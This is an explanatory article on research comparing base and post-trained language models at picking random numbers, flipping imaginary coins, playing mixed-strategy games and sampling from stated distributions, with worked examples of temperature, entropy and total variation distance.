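# Base and aligned language models on random choice, mixed-strategy games and creative writing

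## What are base and aligned models, and what does it mean to be unpredictable?

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train only to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. The result is a base model. They then train it on far less data to follow instructions, give answers that people like and solve problems correctly. Researchers call this second phase post-training and usually call the result an aligned model, which is the kind that nearly all chatbot users are using.

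Post-training makes models much more useful, but several researchers have found that it also makes their answers more alike. An aligned model asked for a random number a thousand times may give the same number in most of its replies. This similarity is a problem in a game where an opponent benefits from guessing the next move, or when thousands of people ask the same model for a poem, but it hardly matters when a question has a single right answer. Researchers still disagree about whether alignment in general causes the narrowing or only particular training recipes do.

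### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating the process for each token in the answer.

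Given the same text, a model computes the same probabilities, apart from rounding differences. All the randomness comes from sampling from those probabilities. So to produce a random number, a model only has to give each permitted number the same probability.

Users can change the probabilities before the draw with a setting called temperature. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying the softmax. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example in which four words could follow "So long and thanks for", with scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that".

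| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 32% | 7% | 2% |
| 1 | 44% | 33% | 15% | 8% |
| 10 | 27% | 26% | 24% | 23% |
| 100 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

At temperature 1, the sampler draws each word with the probability the model gave it. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable word, while high temperatures make the probabilities more even. Temperature acts on the whole vocabulary at once and never changes the words' ranking by probability. The vocabulary has a long tail of tokens that make no sense in context. Jurafsky and Martin point out that each is improbable, but together they have enough probability to produce strange sentences even at temperature 1. Raising the temperature makes these tokens more probable, along with the sensible alternatives to the top word.

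### From a base model to an aligned one

During pretraining, the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model minimizes its average penalty by matching the frequencies in the text. If half the passages that open in a certain way continue with "heads" and half with "tails", the best forecast is 50% for each. These are the frequencies of written text, however, and people who write down a "random" number also pick some numbers more often than others.

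A base model treats a prompt as the opening of a document, which can make it a poor assistant. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example from OpenAI's early work. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, which is a plausible next line in a list of exercises. Web text also contains many questions followed by answers, so a base model can often respond to a plain request, though less reliably than an aligned model.

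Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and continue the same next-token training on them, so the model learns to imitate the responses. The datasets are tiny compared with the pretraining corpus.

Preference tuning comes next, and it needs only judgements about which of two answers is better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) established the standard method at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their 40 contractors wrote example answers for SFT and then ranked outputs from the resulting models. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings, and the language model was then trained to score higher on it, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model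 trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no reward model and instead trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both methods normally restrain how far the model drifts from its starting point, as the KL penalty does in RLHF.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model only when a program confirms that its answer is correct, rather than relying on human preferences. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *Tülu 3* and used the method for mathematics and for instructions where a program can check compliance. They applied SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order, to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and released the model from each stage, which makes Tülu 3 unusually useful for finding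 out which stage changes what. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a more recent open model, covers the same sequence of SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as an experiment that applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

Here, an "aligned" model is one that has been through post-training by methods like these, whether or not it is safe or has good values. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and they did not equate those preferences with human values at large.

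### Variety, accuracy and surprise

People who complain that aligned models are "less random" may mean that the models lack diversity, distributional fidelity or unpredictability. Diversity is how much repeated answers to one prompt differ from each other. Distributional fidelity is how closely the answers' frequencies match a stated target, such as a fair die or the opinions of a country's voters. Unpredictability is how hard it is for an opponent to guess the next answer, even when the opponent knows the model's habits and all its previous output.

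The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 is diverse because no number repeats, but it is easy to guess that 5 comes next. A model that repeatedly counts from 0 to 10 produces every number equally often, so its frequencies match a uniform target perfectly, but an opponent who has spotted the rule can predict every number. Output can also match its target while having very little diversity. A faithful simulation of a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 prints "heads" almost every time. If the model instead gives heads and tails equally often, its output is more diverse and harder to guess, but its frequencies are far from the coin's.

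Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, whatever the answers are. Its formula, in bits, is H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible answer and the sum runs over all of them. Entropy is zero when one answer is certain and reaches its maximum, log₂ *n*, when *n* possible answers are equally likely. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* describe temperature as a control on entropy. In the textbook's four-word example, entropy rises from 0.28 bits at temperature 0.1 to 1.75 bits at temperature 1, and approaches the maximum of 2 bits as the temperature increases further.

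Total variation distance (TV) measures how far a distribution is from a target. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which equals the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. A TV of 0 means the two are identical, and 1 means they have no answer in common.

A model that should pick an integer from 0 to 10 with equal chances might instead answer 7 half the time and each of the other ten numbers 5% of the time. A uniform choice gives each number a probability of 1/11, or 9.1%, so 7 is 40.9 percentage points too high and each other number is 4.1 points too low. The total variation distance (TV) from uniform is therefore 0.41. The 7 contributes 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits of entropy and the other ten numbers together contribute 0.5 × log₂ 20 = 2.16 bits, for a total of 2.66 bits, compared with log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits for the uniform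 distribution. An opponent who always guesses 7 would be right half the time, compared with one time in eleven if the choice were uniform. Raising the temperature to 2 would cut the share of 7s to 24% and the TV to 0.15, which is still far from uniform.

Uniform overall frequencies do not show that a model is choosing randomly. A model that counts through the numbers in a repeating cycle has the maximum entropy of 3.46 bits and a TV of zero when both are computed from those frequencies. Detecting the pattern requires measuring the entropy of the next answer given the earlier ones, which is zero for this model. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, encounter a milder version of this problem when they ask models for whole lists of random numbers.

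### Playing against someone who knows the odds

In game theory, being unpredictable can improve a player's results. A pure strategy fixes a player's move in every situation, while a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each available move. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows a player's pure strategy can win every round, for example by playing paper against someone who always plays rock.

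Suppose a win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. An opponent who plays paper beats rock and loses to scissors, and so gains *r* − *s* per round on average. Playing scissors gains *p* − *r*, and rock gains *s* − *p*. The player's exploitability is the largest of these three values, which is the average gain per round for an opponent who knows the probabilities and chooses the best reply. It is 1 for a player who always plays rock, and 0 only when all three probabilities are one third.

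If both players choose rock, paper or scissors with equal probability, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. A set of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium, and this is the game's only one. Mixing evenly protects a player from losing on average, but it also averages zero against an opponent who plays rock every time. To exploit such an opponent, a player has to leave the equilibrium and become exploitable too.

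West and Potts use a simpler measure, determinism, which is the probability of the player's most likely move. It ranges from 1/3 for an even mix to 1 for a player who always makes the same move. Determinism is easy to interpret but coarser than exploitability. For example, two players who each choose rock half the time both have a determinism of 0.5, but the one who splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors concedes 0.25 points a round, while the one who otherwise always chooses paper concedes 0.5.

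The safest mix can also be uneven. If rock's win over scissors is worth 2 points instead of 1, the equilibrium is to play paper half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time. A player who keeps to equal thirds then loses an average of a third of a point per round to an opponent who always plays rock. A model therefore has to work out the right probabilities and choose its moves by them without following a pattern. In the ordinary game, strict rotation through rock, paper and scissors has the right frequencies but loses every round once the opponent notices.

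### How the question arose

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a November forum post by a writer using the name Janus about work done at the AI safety company Conjecture, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Mode collapse means that a model puts most of its probability on one or a few answers when many would be acceptable. Asked for a number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly widely, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. When asked an odd question such as "are bugs real?" repeatedly, text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same paragraph every time. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent.

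The post originally blamed RLHF. Janus added a correction after learning from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported more collapse in that model, which was trained with supervised fine-tuning, than in OpenAI's RLHF models. So the effect was documented early, but its cause was in doubt from the start. Some of the concentration is also deliberate. If a claim is 80% likely to be true, users are better served by "probably" every time than by "yes" in four replies out of five and "no" in the fifth.

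Writers had noticed something similar. Brent Katz, Josh Morgenthau and Simon Rich edited *I Am Code* (2023), a book of poems from code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that had not been through the training that shaped ChatGPT. An extract in Daily Maverick, *The tortured 'I' in AI*, describes ChatGPT as "polite and predictable" and the older model as "raw and unhinged". This is weak evidence, because the editors chose from hundreds of poems a day and had prompted the model to write about its hardships and its ambivalence towards people. In a 2024 radio broadcast, This American Life's *That Other Guy*, Rich found the jokes of a still newer, unreleased model better than those of code-davinci-002, so the editors' complaint was not about newer models in general.

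West and Potts cite that broadcast at the opening of their paper and test the suspicion in a controlled experiment. They compare the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions of it on random numbers, two games and short poems, and report that the base model does best in each area. The tasks measure different properties. Asking for a single random integer tests how closely a model's answers follow a uniform distribution, and the games test how easily an opponent can exploit the model. In the poetry contest, human judges choose the most original poem, so a model could win by writing the same startling poem every time.

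## Which models come closer to picking a random number?

Base models usually come closer than their aligned versions, although they are not perfectly uniform either. West and Potts asked Llama 3.1 models to "Generate a random integer, uniformly between 0 and 10 (inclusive)" and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. They tested the base model and four aligned versions, each in two sizes, with 8 billion (8B) and 70 billion (70B) parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts during training. Three of the aligned versions, Tulu-SFT, Tulu-DPO and Tulu-Full, come from the successive stages of Tülu 3. The fourth, Llama-Instruct, is Meta's own assistant.

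### One number at a time

West and Potts measure distance from uniform with Pearson's χ² (chi-squared). For each of the eleven numbers, they square the difference between the actual and expected counts and divide by the expected count, then add up the results. With 1,500 draws, the expected count is about 136. A model that picked uniformly at random would score about 10 on average, while one that answered 7 half the time and spread its other answers evenly would score about 3,000.

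Both base models deviated from uniform more than a true random sample did, but the aligned models' scores were about ten or more times worse than the base models'. Llama-Instruct was the worst, answering 7 most of the time, and Tulu-SFT was the best of the aligned models. The base models also gave 7 more often than any other number, but by a much smaller margin. West and Potts therefore suggest that the bias toward 7 may begin in pretraining and that post-training makes it worse.

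Every 70B model, including the base model, picked numbers less uniformly than its 8B counterpart, even though larger models do better on most tasks. The 70B models also ran at lower numerical precision to fit on the available hardware, so they differed from the 8B models in more than size.

An aligned model's probabilities are less spread out than a base model's, but raising the temperature to correct for this did not bring any of the four aligned 8B models as close to uniform as the base model. West and Potts sampled at temperatures of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. For each aligned model, they used the lowest temperature at which its next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. Much of the added entropy came from tokens that were not valid answers.

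Raising the temperature only partly corrects a very strong preference, even when every answer is valid. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one model, asked 200 times for a random integer from 1 to 10, answered 7 in 97% of its replies. If 7 had a 97% probability at temperature 1 and the other nine numbers shared the remaining 3% equally, 7 would still make up 65% of answers at temperature 2 and 42% at temperature 3. Ruling out the favorite did not make the model choose evenly either. Asked for a number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of its replies. When the prompt told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of its replies.

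### Computing the probabilities exactly

Counting a model's answers over a hundred draws, or even 1,500, gives poor estimates for the numbers it rarely picks, and the counts also depend on the sampling settings. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, avoided both problems by reading the probabilities directly from the model.

To find the probability of the answer 17, Ansari takes each way of writing it and multiplies together the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The result is then multiplied by the probability that the model stops there. In symbols,

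P(*n*) = Σ over spellings *v* of [ Π over tokens *i* of P(*vᵢ* | prompt, earlier tokens) ] × P(stop | prompt, *v*).

The sum has two terms for each number because models usually have different tokens for "17" with and without a leading space. The stopping probability matters because one answer can be the start of another. Suppose a model that writes numbers digit by digit starts 30% of its replies with 1, but stops after that digit in a fifth of those cases. The probability of the answer 1 is 6%, and the other 24% belongs to answers such as 14 and 17.

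The probability of a valid answer is the sum of P(*n*) over every number in the range. Ansari divides each P(*n*) by this total to get the distribution among valid answers, then computes its total variation distance (TV) from uniform. The method leaves out unusual spellings, such as 17 written as separate tokens for 1 and 7 by a model that has a single token for 17. As a check, Ansari sampled 5,000 replies from one small model. Their TV was 0.73, compared with 0.71 from the calculation. Random variation in a finite sample tends to raise TV slightly.

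Ansari applied the method to 18 families of open models, none larger than 8B, using the ranges 1 to 5, 1 to 10, 1 to 20, 1 to 30 and 1 to 100. In 15 pairs, the base model and its instruction-tuned version both gave valid answers often enough to compare, and the tuned model was further from uniform in all 15. The table shows six of these pairs for numbers from 1 to 30, where the greatest possible TV is 0.967.

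| Model | TV, base | TV, tuned | Base favorite | Tuned favorite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 15 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.225 | 0.504 | 17 | 25 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

Google's gemma-3-4b is the most extreme case. Its base version gives 17 a probability of about 3%, slightly less than an even share, and its tuned version gives it 99.96%. Hugging Face's SmolLM2-1.7B changed the least of the 15.

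Eight of the 15 pairs belong to Alibaba's Qwen series and probably share much of their training, so the pairs are not independent experiments. But the other seven come from four different developers and all moved in the same direction, which makes it unlikely that West and Potts had found a quirk of Llama 3.1.

However, the finding compares base and tuned versions of the same model, and some tuned models are more random than other base models. The tuned SmolLM2, with a TV of 0.260, is closer to uniform than the base version of Qwen3-8B, at 0.475. In Ansari's results, TV also does not rise or fall steadily with model size. The four Qwen3 base models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, have TVs of 0.225, 0.445, 0.196 and 0.475 respectively.

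The exact probabilities also show that the sampling software explains little of the models' apparent preference for certain numbers. Many systems use a setting called top-p, which discards the least likely tokens before each draw and keeps only the smallest set whose probabilities add up to, say, 95%. This could make a mild preference look stronger, but at temperature 1 it typically added only 0.035 to the TV, which is small compared with the effect of tuning in most pairs.

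Post-training often changes which number a model favors, whereas lowering the temperature would only make the base model's favorite more dominant. The favorite changes after tuning in 12 of Ansari's 15 pairs. In some cases the base model was so close to uniform that its favorite led by very little, but the change in Qwen3-1.7B is harder to explain that way. The base model picks 17 with a probability of 18%, more than five times what an even choice would give. The tuned version picks 15 with a probability of 99.3% and almost never picks 17.

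West and Potts's explanation, that post-training amplifies an existing bias, fits small ranges better than large ones. When choosing from 1 to 10, most of the base models that Ansari tested already prefer 7, and 7 is the favorite in 28 of 33 tests of tuned models. (There are more tests than models because Ansari ran tuned models with two versions of the prompt.) Tuned models agree less in larger ranges. The most common favorite from 1 to 20 is 14, in 12 of the 33 tests, and the most common from 1 to 100 is 42, in 13.

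### Do models choose numbers as people do?

People do not choose evenly either. Ansari compares the models with a study by the psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka, who asked 558 passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. When they combined their results with three earlier studies, 28.4% of 1,770 people had chosen 7, nearly three times an even share. Kubovy and Psotka proposed that people look for an answer that seems spontaneous, and 7 fits because 0 and 1 are at the end of the range, 5 is in the middle, and the other numbers belong to the familiar series 2, 4, 6, 8 or 3, 6, 9.

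Tuned models follow some of this pattern, most clearly in avoiding the ends of the range. Base models already pick the lowest and highest numbers only 30% to 60% as often as an average number in between, and tuned models almost never pick them. Tuned models also tend to prefer odd numbers, but most do so only when choosing from 1 to 100, where base models already have a weak preference for them. Tuned models show almost no sign of avoiding the midpoint, and when choosing from 1 to 5, nearly all of them pick 3 most often.

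Unlike base models, tuned models also avoid round numbers. When choosing from 1 to 100, base models pick multiples of 10 about 92% as often as they would if every number were equally likely, while tuned models almost never pick them. These comparisons exclude 100 because it is an endpoint. The effect also appears in the ranges up to 20 and 30, but there it depends on only one or two numbers.

Ansari notes that Kubovy and Psotka's explanation does not cover the avoidance of round numbers, and treats it as a habit with no counterpart in the human research cited. However, *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) describes a survey in which the YouTube channel Veritasium asked 200,000 people for numbers from 1 to 100. Multiples of 10 were the least popular choices, while 7, 37, 73 and 77 were among the most popular. The channel's audience is not a representative sample, but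 the result makes it plausible that tuned models are also imitating people when they avoid round numbers. It is unknown where they would have learned this, because developers have not published the post-training data for most of these models in a form that would show it.

If the preferences come from text that people wrote, they might vary by language. Coronado-Blázquez tested this with 75,600 requests to six post-trained models in seven languages, using three number ranges and six temperatures. The models generally preferred 3 when choosing from 1 to 5 and 7 when choosing from 1 to 10, but some favorites changed with the language. At temperature 2, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 to every English request for a number from 1 to 10, but to only 54% of requests in Spanish and 34% in Japanese. Llama 3.1 8B preferred 8 in Chinese and Russian, and DeepSeek-R1 preferred 5 in Chinese.

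These differences suggest that training text affects which number a model favors. They cannot show whether pretraining or post-training is responsible, because Coronado-Blázquez tested no base models. Ansari did test base models, but only with English prompts.

DeepSeek-R1 was the only one of the six models that wrote out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning referred to imaginary dice, the time of day and the number of letters in a random word, and sometimes went through about 40 candidates for a single answer. Its answers were among the most varied in the study but still far from uniform.

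### Lists of random numbers

A model asked for one number per conversation has no access to its earlier answers. If it did, it might avoid repeating a 7. West and Potts tested this by asking the same Llama 3.1 models for ten random numbers from 0 to 10 in one reply. Every model's overall frequencies became closer to uniform. The table gives their χ² scores. Truly random draws would again average about 10.

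| Model | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 13.9 | 29.2 |
| Llama-Instruct | 115.1 | 43.6 |
| Tulu-SFT | 52.3 | 21.8 |
| Tulu-DPO | 100.8 | 22.9 |
| Tulu-Full | 129.1 | 18.3 |

The base model is clearly the best at 8B, but all three Tülu models beat it at 70B. Taken alone, the 70B scores suggest that alignment improves randomness when a model's earlier output is in its context.

The base models come closer to random in how often numbers repeat within a list, however. If ten numbers are drawn independently from eleven, the expected number of different values is 11 × (1 − (10/11)¹⁰), or about 6.8, which leaves about 3.2 repeats. The chance of no repeats is 11!/11¹⁰, or 0.15%. Lists from a true random number generator most often contained three repeats, as did those from both base models. Lists from every aligned model most often contained none.

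Avoiding repeats almost automatically makes the overall frequencies more even. A list of ten different numbers from 0 to 10 leaves out only one. Even if a model left out the same number every time, its total variation distance from uniform would be just 0.09, whereas a model that gives one number at a time can reach 0.91 by always giving the same one.

Avoiding repeats also lowers χ². If a model writes ten different numbers in every list and picks the number to leave out at random, its χ² will average 1, because the counts vary much less than they would in independent draws. Tulu-Full's score of 18.3 at 70B is therefore not especially low for a model whose most common result is a list without repeats. The score also does not show that Tulu-Full is a better random number generator than the base model, which scored 29.2.

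The base model's score of 29.2 is a real flaw, since independent uniform draws would score that high only about once in 900 tests. But the aligned models' lists are easier to predict, which the frequencies don't show. Someone who has seen nine different numbers and knows that the model avoids repeats can narrow the tenth to two candidates and guess correctly half the time, instead of one time in eleven.

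West and Potts also found that in Llama-Instruct, Tulu-DPO and Tulu-Full, some numbers were much more likely to appear in certain positions in the list. The base model and Tulu-SFT showed relatively little of this.

Earlier research had found the same combination of even frequencies and missing repeats. Harrison (2024), in *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance*, asked ChatGPT-3.5 for 10,000 lists of random digits, averaging about 300 digits each. Each digit made up between 9.9% and 10.3% of the total, very close to the ideal 10%. Neighboring digits should also match 10% of the time, but they matched only 0.1% of the time. In a study of people doing a similar task, the figure was 7.6%, so people also avoided repeats, but far less than ChatGPT did.

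Researchers still often test models by asking for many numbers at once. For example, *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) uses a prompt that asks for an exact number of samples in one reply. According to Ansari, that study gets different results from lists than from separate requests, as one would expect if models adjust each number to the ones before it.

### Coin flips

Psychologists have long studied human randomness by asking people to imagine flipping a coin. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, gave this task to several post-trained models. At temperature 1, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 answered "heads" every time when asked to flip one fair coin. GPT-4 did so in 89% of replies and a Qwen model in 81%. About 80% of people also begin an imagined series of flips with heads.

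When Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked models for 20 coin flips, the models switched between heads and tails too often. Eight flips of a fair coin contain 3.5 switches on average, but most models averaged around five, even at high temperatures. People also switch too often, after about 60% of flips, or roughly four times in eight flips. Llama 3 began 97% of its series with heads, tails, heads, heads.

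Copying from the training data does not seem to explain the switching. Van Koevering and Kleinberg found very few series of coin flips in large collections of web text. In the sequences of the letters H and T that do appear, mostly in computer code, an H is usually followed by another H. The models also switched too often when the prompt described random walks or the assignment of patients to treatments instead of coins. This suggests that the models have a general notion of what randomness should look like, as people do.

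Van Koevering and Kleinberg's coin-flip study could not show whether this notion comes from pretraining or post-training. West and Potts's number lists partly answer that question for Llama 3.1. The base model repeats numbers about as often as expected by chance, so the strong avoidance of repeats appears only after post-training.

### Could the prompts explain the difference?

The main objection to these comparisons is that base and aligned models receive different prompts. West and Potts use each aligned model's chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Llama-Instruct is also told that it is an expert at following human instructions. The base model gets the request as plain text, sometimes worded slightly differently because base models often respond poorly to direct commands. Some of the apparent effect of training could therefore come from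 the prompt.

Chat templates do reduce variety in other tasks. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with and without the template. The tasks included answering questions, finishing stories and inventing news items. Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. For one set of story openings, removing the template doubled the average difference in meaning between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's continuations, from 0.19 to 0.38. The average rose from 0.39 to 0.56 for the 8B version of Tulu-SFT, one of the models West and Potts tested.

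Yun and colleagues did not test random numbers, so the size of the effect on them is unknown. But since the model's training was the same in both conditions, their results show that the prompt alone can make a large difference.

Chat models often begin with a few introductory words, while a base model completing a pattern gives the number immediately. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, starts its reply with "Sure" 41% of the time. To make the comparison fairer, Ansari starts each tuned model's reply with "Answer: " so that the number has to come next. The base model sees two examples of similar requests with answers, followed by the real request and "A:".

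Starting the reply with "Answer: " matters little for the models whose answers are most concentrated. The tuned gemma-3-4b has a TV of 0.963 without this prefix and 0.966 with it. For Qwen3-4B, the figures are 0.926 and 0.946. The difference between base and tuned models is far larger, so chatty introductions cannot explain it.

The rest of the prompt still differs, since the tuned models get a chat template and no examples, while the base models get two examples and no template. The answers in the examples are 4 and 9, and having two different numbers in the prompt might make a base model more likely to vary its own answers. Ansari chose example ranges that don't match any of the tests and reports that neither 4 nor 9 became a base model's most common answer. That rules out simple copying, but the examples could still make the base models' answers more varied.

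Ansari's measure also ignores invalid answers, which hides a weakness of some base models. The base version of gemma-3-1b gives a valid number only 34% of the time when the range is 1 to 30. Tuned models can have an advantage because they are better at giving valid answers. In *UnpredictaBench*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) tested models mostly on non-uniform distributions and found that instruction tuning slightly improved the main score in all three pairs they compared.

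The template probably doesn't fully explain the number results. All three Tülu models use the same template, yet West and Potts found that Tulu-SFT was closer to uniform than the two versions with further training.

A model also learns to respond to a template's markers mainly through post-training, so if the markers make a tuned model less random, that is partly an effect of post-training. The distinction between the template's effect and post-training's makes no practical difference to someone using an ordinary chatbot, which always applies its template.

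The difference in prompts matters for deciding whether post-training has destroyed an ability or only made it harder to reach. If a tuned model chose almost uniformly when given a base model's prompt, it would still have the ability. Giving both models in each pair exactly the same text, with the two examples and no template, would test this directly. Ansari ran tuned models only with their chat templates, so we can't tell from the study how much of the difference between base and tuned models would remain.

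## Can models sample from a distribution they can describe?

Models often cannot sample from a distribution they can describe. A model might do poorly on "pick a random number" only because it misread the request, so several 2026 studies put the exact probabilities in the prompt. For example, in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Chaemin Jang, Jihee Kim and Dongman Lee instructed GPT-4o, a post-trained OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. They sent the request in 200 separate calls, so that no reply could depend on an earlier one, and got 200 As. When they asked for the distribution itself in a single call, the model gave the right split.

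### One answer to every request

GPT-4o's answers depended on the stated probabilities, but it picked the likelier option every time. When Jang and colleagues swapped the probabilities of A and B, so that B became likelier, it answered B all 200 times. Always picking the likelier option leaves a total variation distance (TV) of 0.30 from a 70/30 target. Another prompt asked for 1 half the time, 5 half the time and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o avoided 2, 3 and 4 but also never gave 5.

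A higher temperature cannot repair this in practice. Jang and colleagues read the model's scores for A and B and measured the gap between them in nats. Each nat makes the leading option *e*, or about 2.7, times more probable relative to the other. With a gap of 14 nats, A is about 1.2 million times as probable as B. Temperature divides the gap, so a 70/30 split requires

e^(14/T) = 0.7/0.3, which gives T = 14 / ln(0.7/0.3) = 14 / 0.847 ≈ 16.5.

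The measured gap in log-probability between A and B was 14.75 nats, so a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17.4, at which the output would be nonsense. OpenAI's interface allows a maximum temperature of 2, where even a 14-nat gap makes A about 1,100 times as probable as B. Asking for a 70/30 split made the model more deterministic, increasing the gap from 6.5 nats to 14.75.

Newer models differ widely on the same test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, gave its more common answer 77% of the time. GPT-5.4 did worse on other targets than on this test, but its average TV over a set of five targets was 0.29, lower than GPT-4o's 0.52 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.47.

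### Ten ways of asking

Jang and colleagues tried ten prompts on GPT-4o with those five targets: a uniform choice from 1 to 5, a fair coin, the 70/30 split and two uneven distributions over five options. Eight prompts asked for one answer per call. Another asked for a list of 20 answers, and the last asked for the probabilities, from which an ordinary program then drew the samples.

| Prompt | Average TV |
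|---|---|
| Plain request for one answer | 0.52 |
| Report of the model's past answer frequencies | 0.47 |
| Apology from the user for unclear instructions | 0.48 |
| Past frequencies described in the third person | 0.50 |
| Explicit warning about mode collapse | 0.52 |
| Twenty example answers in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Instructions to go through the steps of a random draw silently | 0.43 |
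| Sampling algorithm worked through in writing | 0.48 |
| List of 20 answers in one reply | 0.03 |
| Probabilities as numbers | 0.03 |

The written algorithm failed because GPT-4o could not supply a random number. Under this prompt, the model should write a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and then look up the matching option. For the 70/30 split, that is A if *u* is below 0.7 and B otherwise. GPT-4o applied the rule correctly in every reply, but its values of *u* ran only from 0.23 to 0.65, so it always answered A.

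The success of the last two prompts is less impressive than it looks in the table, because the prompts included the targets and describing them took little more than copying. Survey questions are a better test because the model has to supply the distribution itself.

Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. They give the model a short description of a person, ask it a question, and repeat this for many imaginary people. Jang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o for 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using 100 personas that specified race, sex, age, education, income and party. The average TV between the combined answers and those of Pew's respondents was 0.46. It fell to 0.22 when the researchers asked GPT-4o, without personas, what percentage of people would choose each option.

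Part of the problem was that each persona's answers to a question barely varied. In 57 of 100 combinations of persona and question, the answer was the same all 50 times. Matching the personas to the people who had answered each question did not help (TV 0.48), but varying the order of the options and the wording of the question reduced the TV to 0.36.

Asking for percentages was more accurate even on the 25 questions where those percentages were furthest from Pew's, with a TV of 0.34 against 0.49 for personas. However, Pew publishes its results, so some may have been in GPT-4o's training data. A new survey on an unfamiliar topic would be a harder test. A list of percentages is also no use in a simulation where each imaginary person has to act individually.

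### Why lists look better than separate calls

Asking a model for many answers at once can make it look more random than it is, as with West and Potts's number lists. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, by Minda Zhao, Yilun Du and Mengyu Wang, tests 11 post-trained models on 15 standard distributions, including the bell curve and a biased coin. The researchers asked each model for 1,000 values from each distribution in a single reply, and then for one value in each of 1,000 separate calls. With a single reply, the median model passed a statistical test on one distribution and the best model passed on six. With separate calls, ten models passed on none and the other passed on one.

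Separate calls all draw from the same probabilities, so any bias in those probabilities remains however many calls we make. More calls only let us measure the bias more precisely, because the random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of calls.

A model that generates many numbers in a single reply can compensate for earlier ones, but its mistakes can also accumulate. Zhao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 generate lists of different lengths and found that the fit to the target distribution got worse beyond about 1,000 values.

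Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's accurate lists of 20 values and found nearly the same order in each one. For the fair coin, the lists mostly alternated between heads and tails. When they used the same prompt to ask for a list of one value, GPT-4o again failed to match the target distribution, with a TV between 0.30 and 0.60 depending on the target.

In *D-Models and E-Models*, Jia Gu, Huawei Shen and colleagues (2026) looked at the probabilities models assigned to each possible number as they wrote such lists. One group, which included Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek-V3, generally gave more than 90% of the probability to a single number at every step. The favored number changed from step to step, so the finished list still came fairly close to the target. For a nearly flat distribution over nine numbers, DeepSeek-V3's lists had a TV of about 0.05. Another group, including Mistral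 Small and GPT-4o, spread its probability more like the target at each step, though still too narrowly. A reader could easily mistake one group for the other from the finished lists alone.

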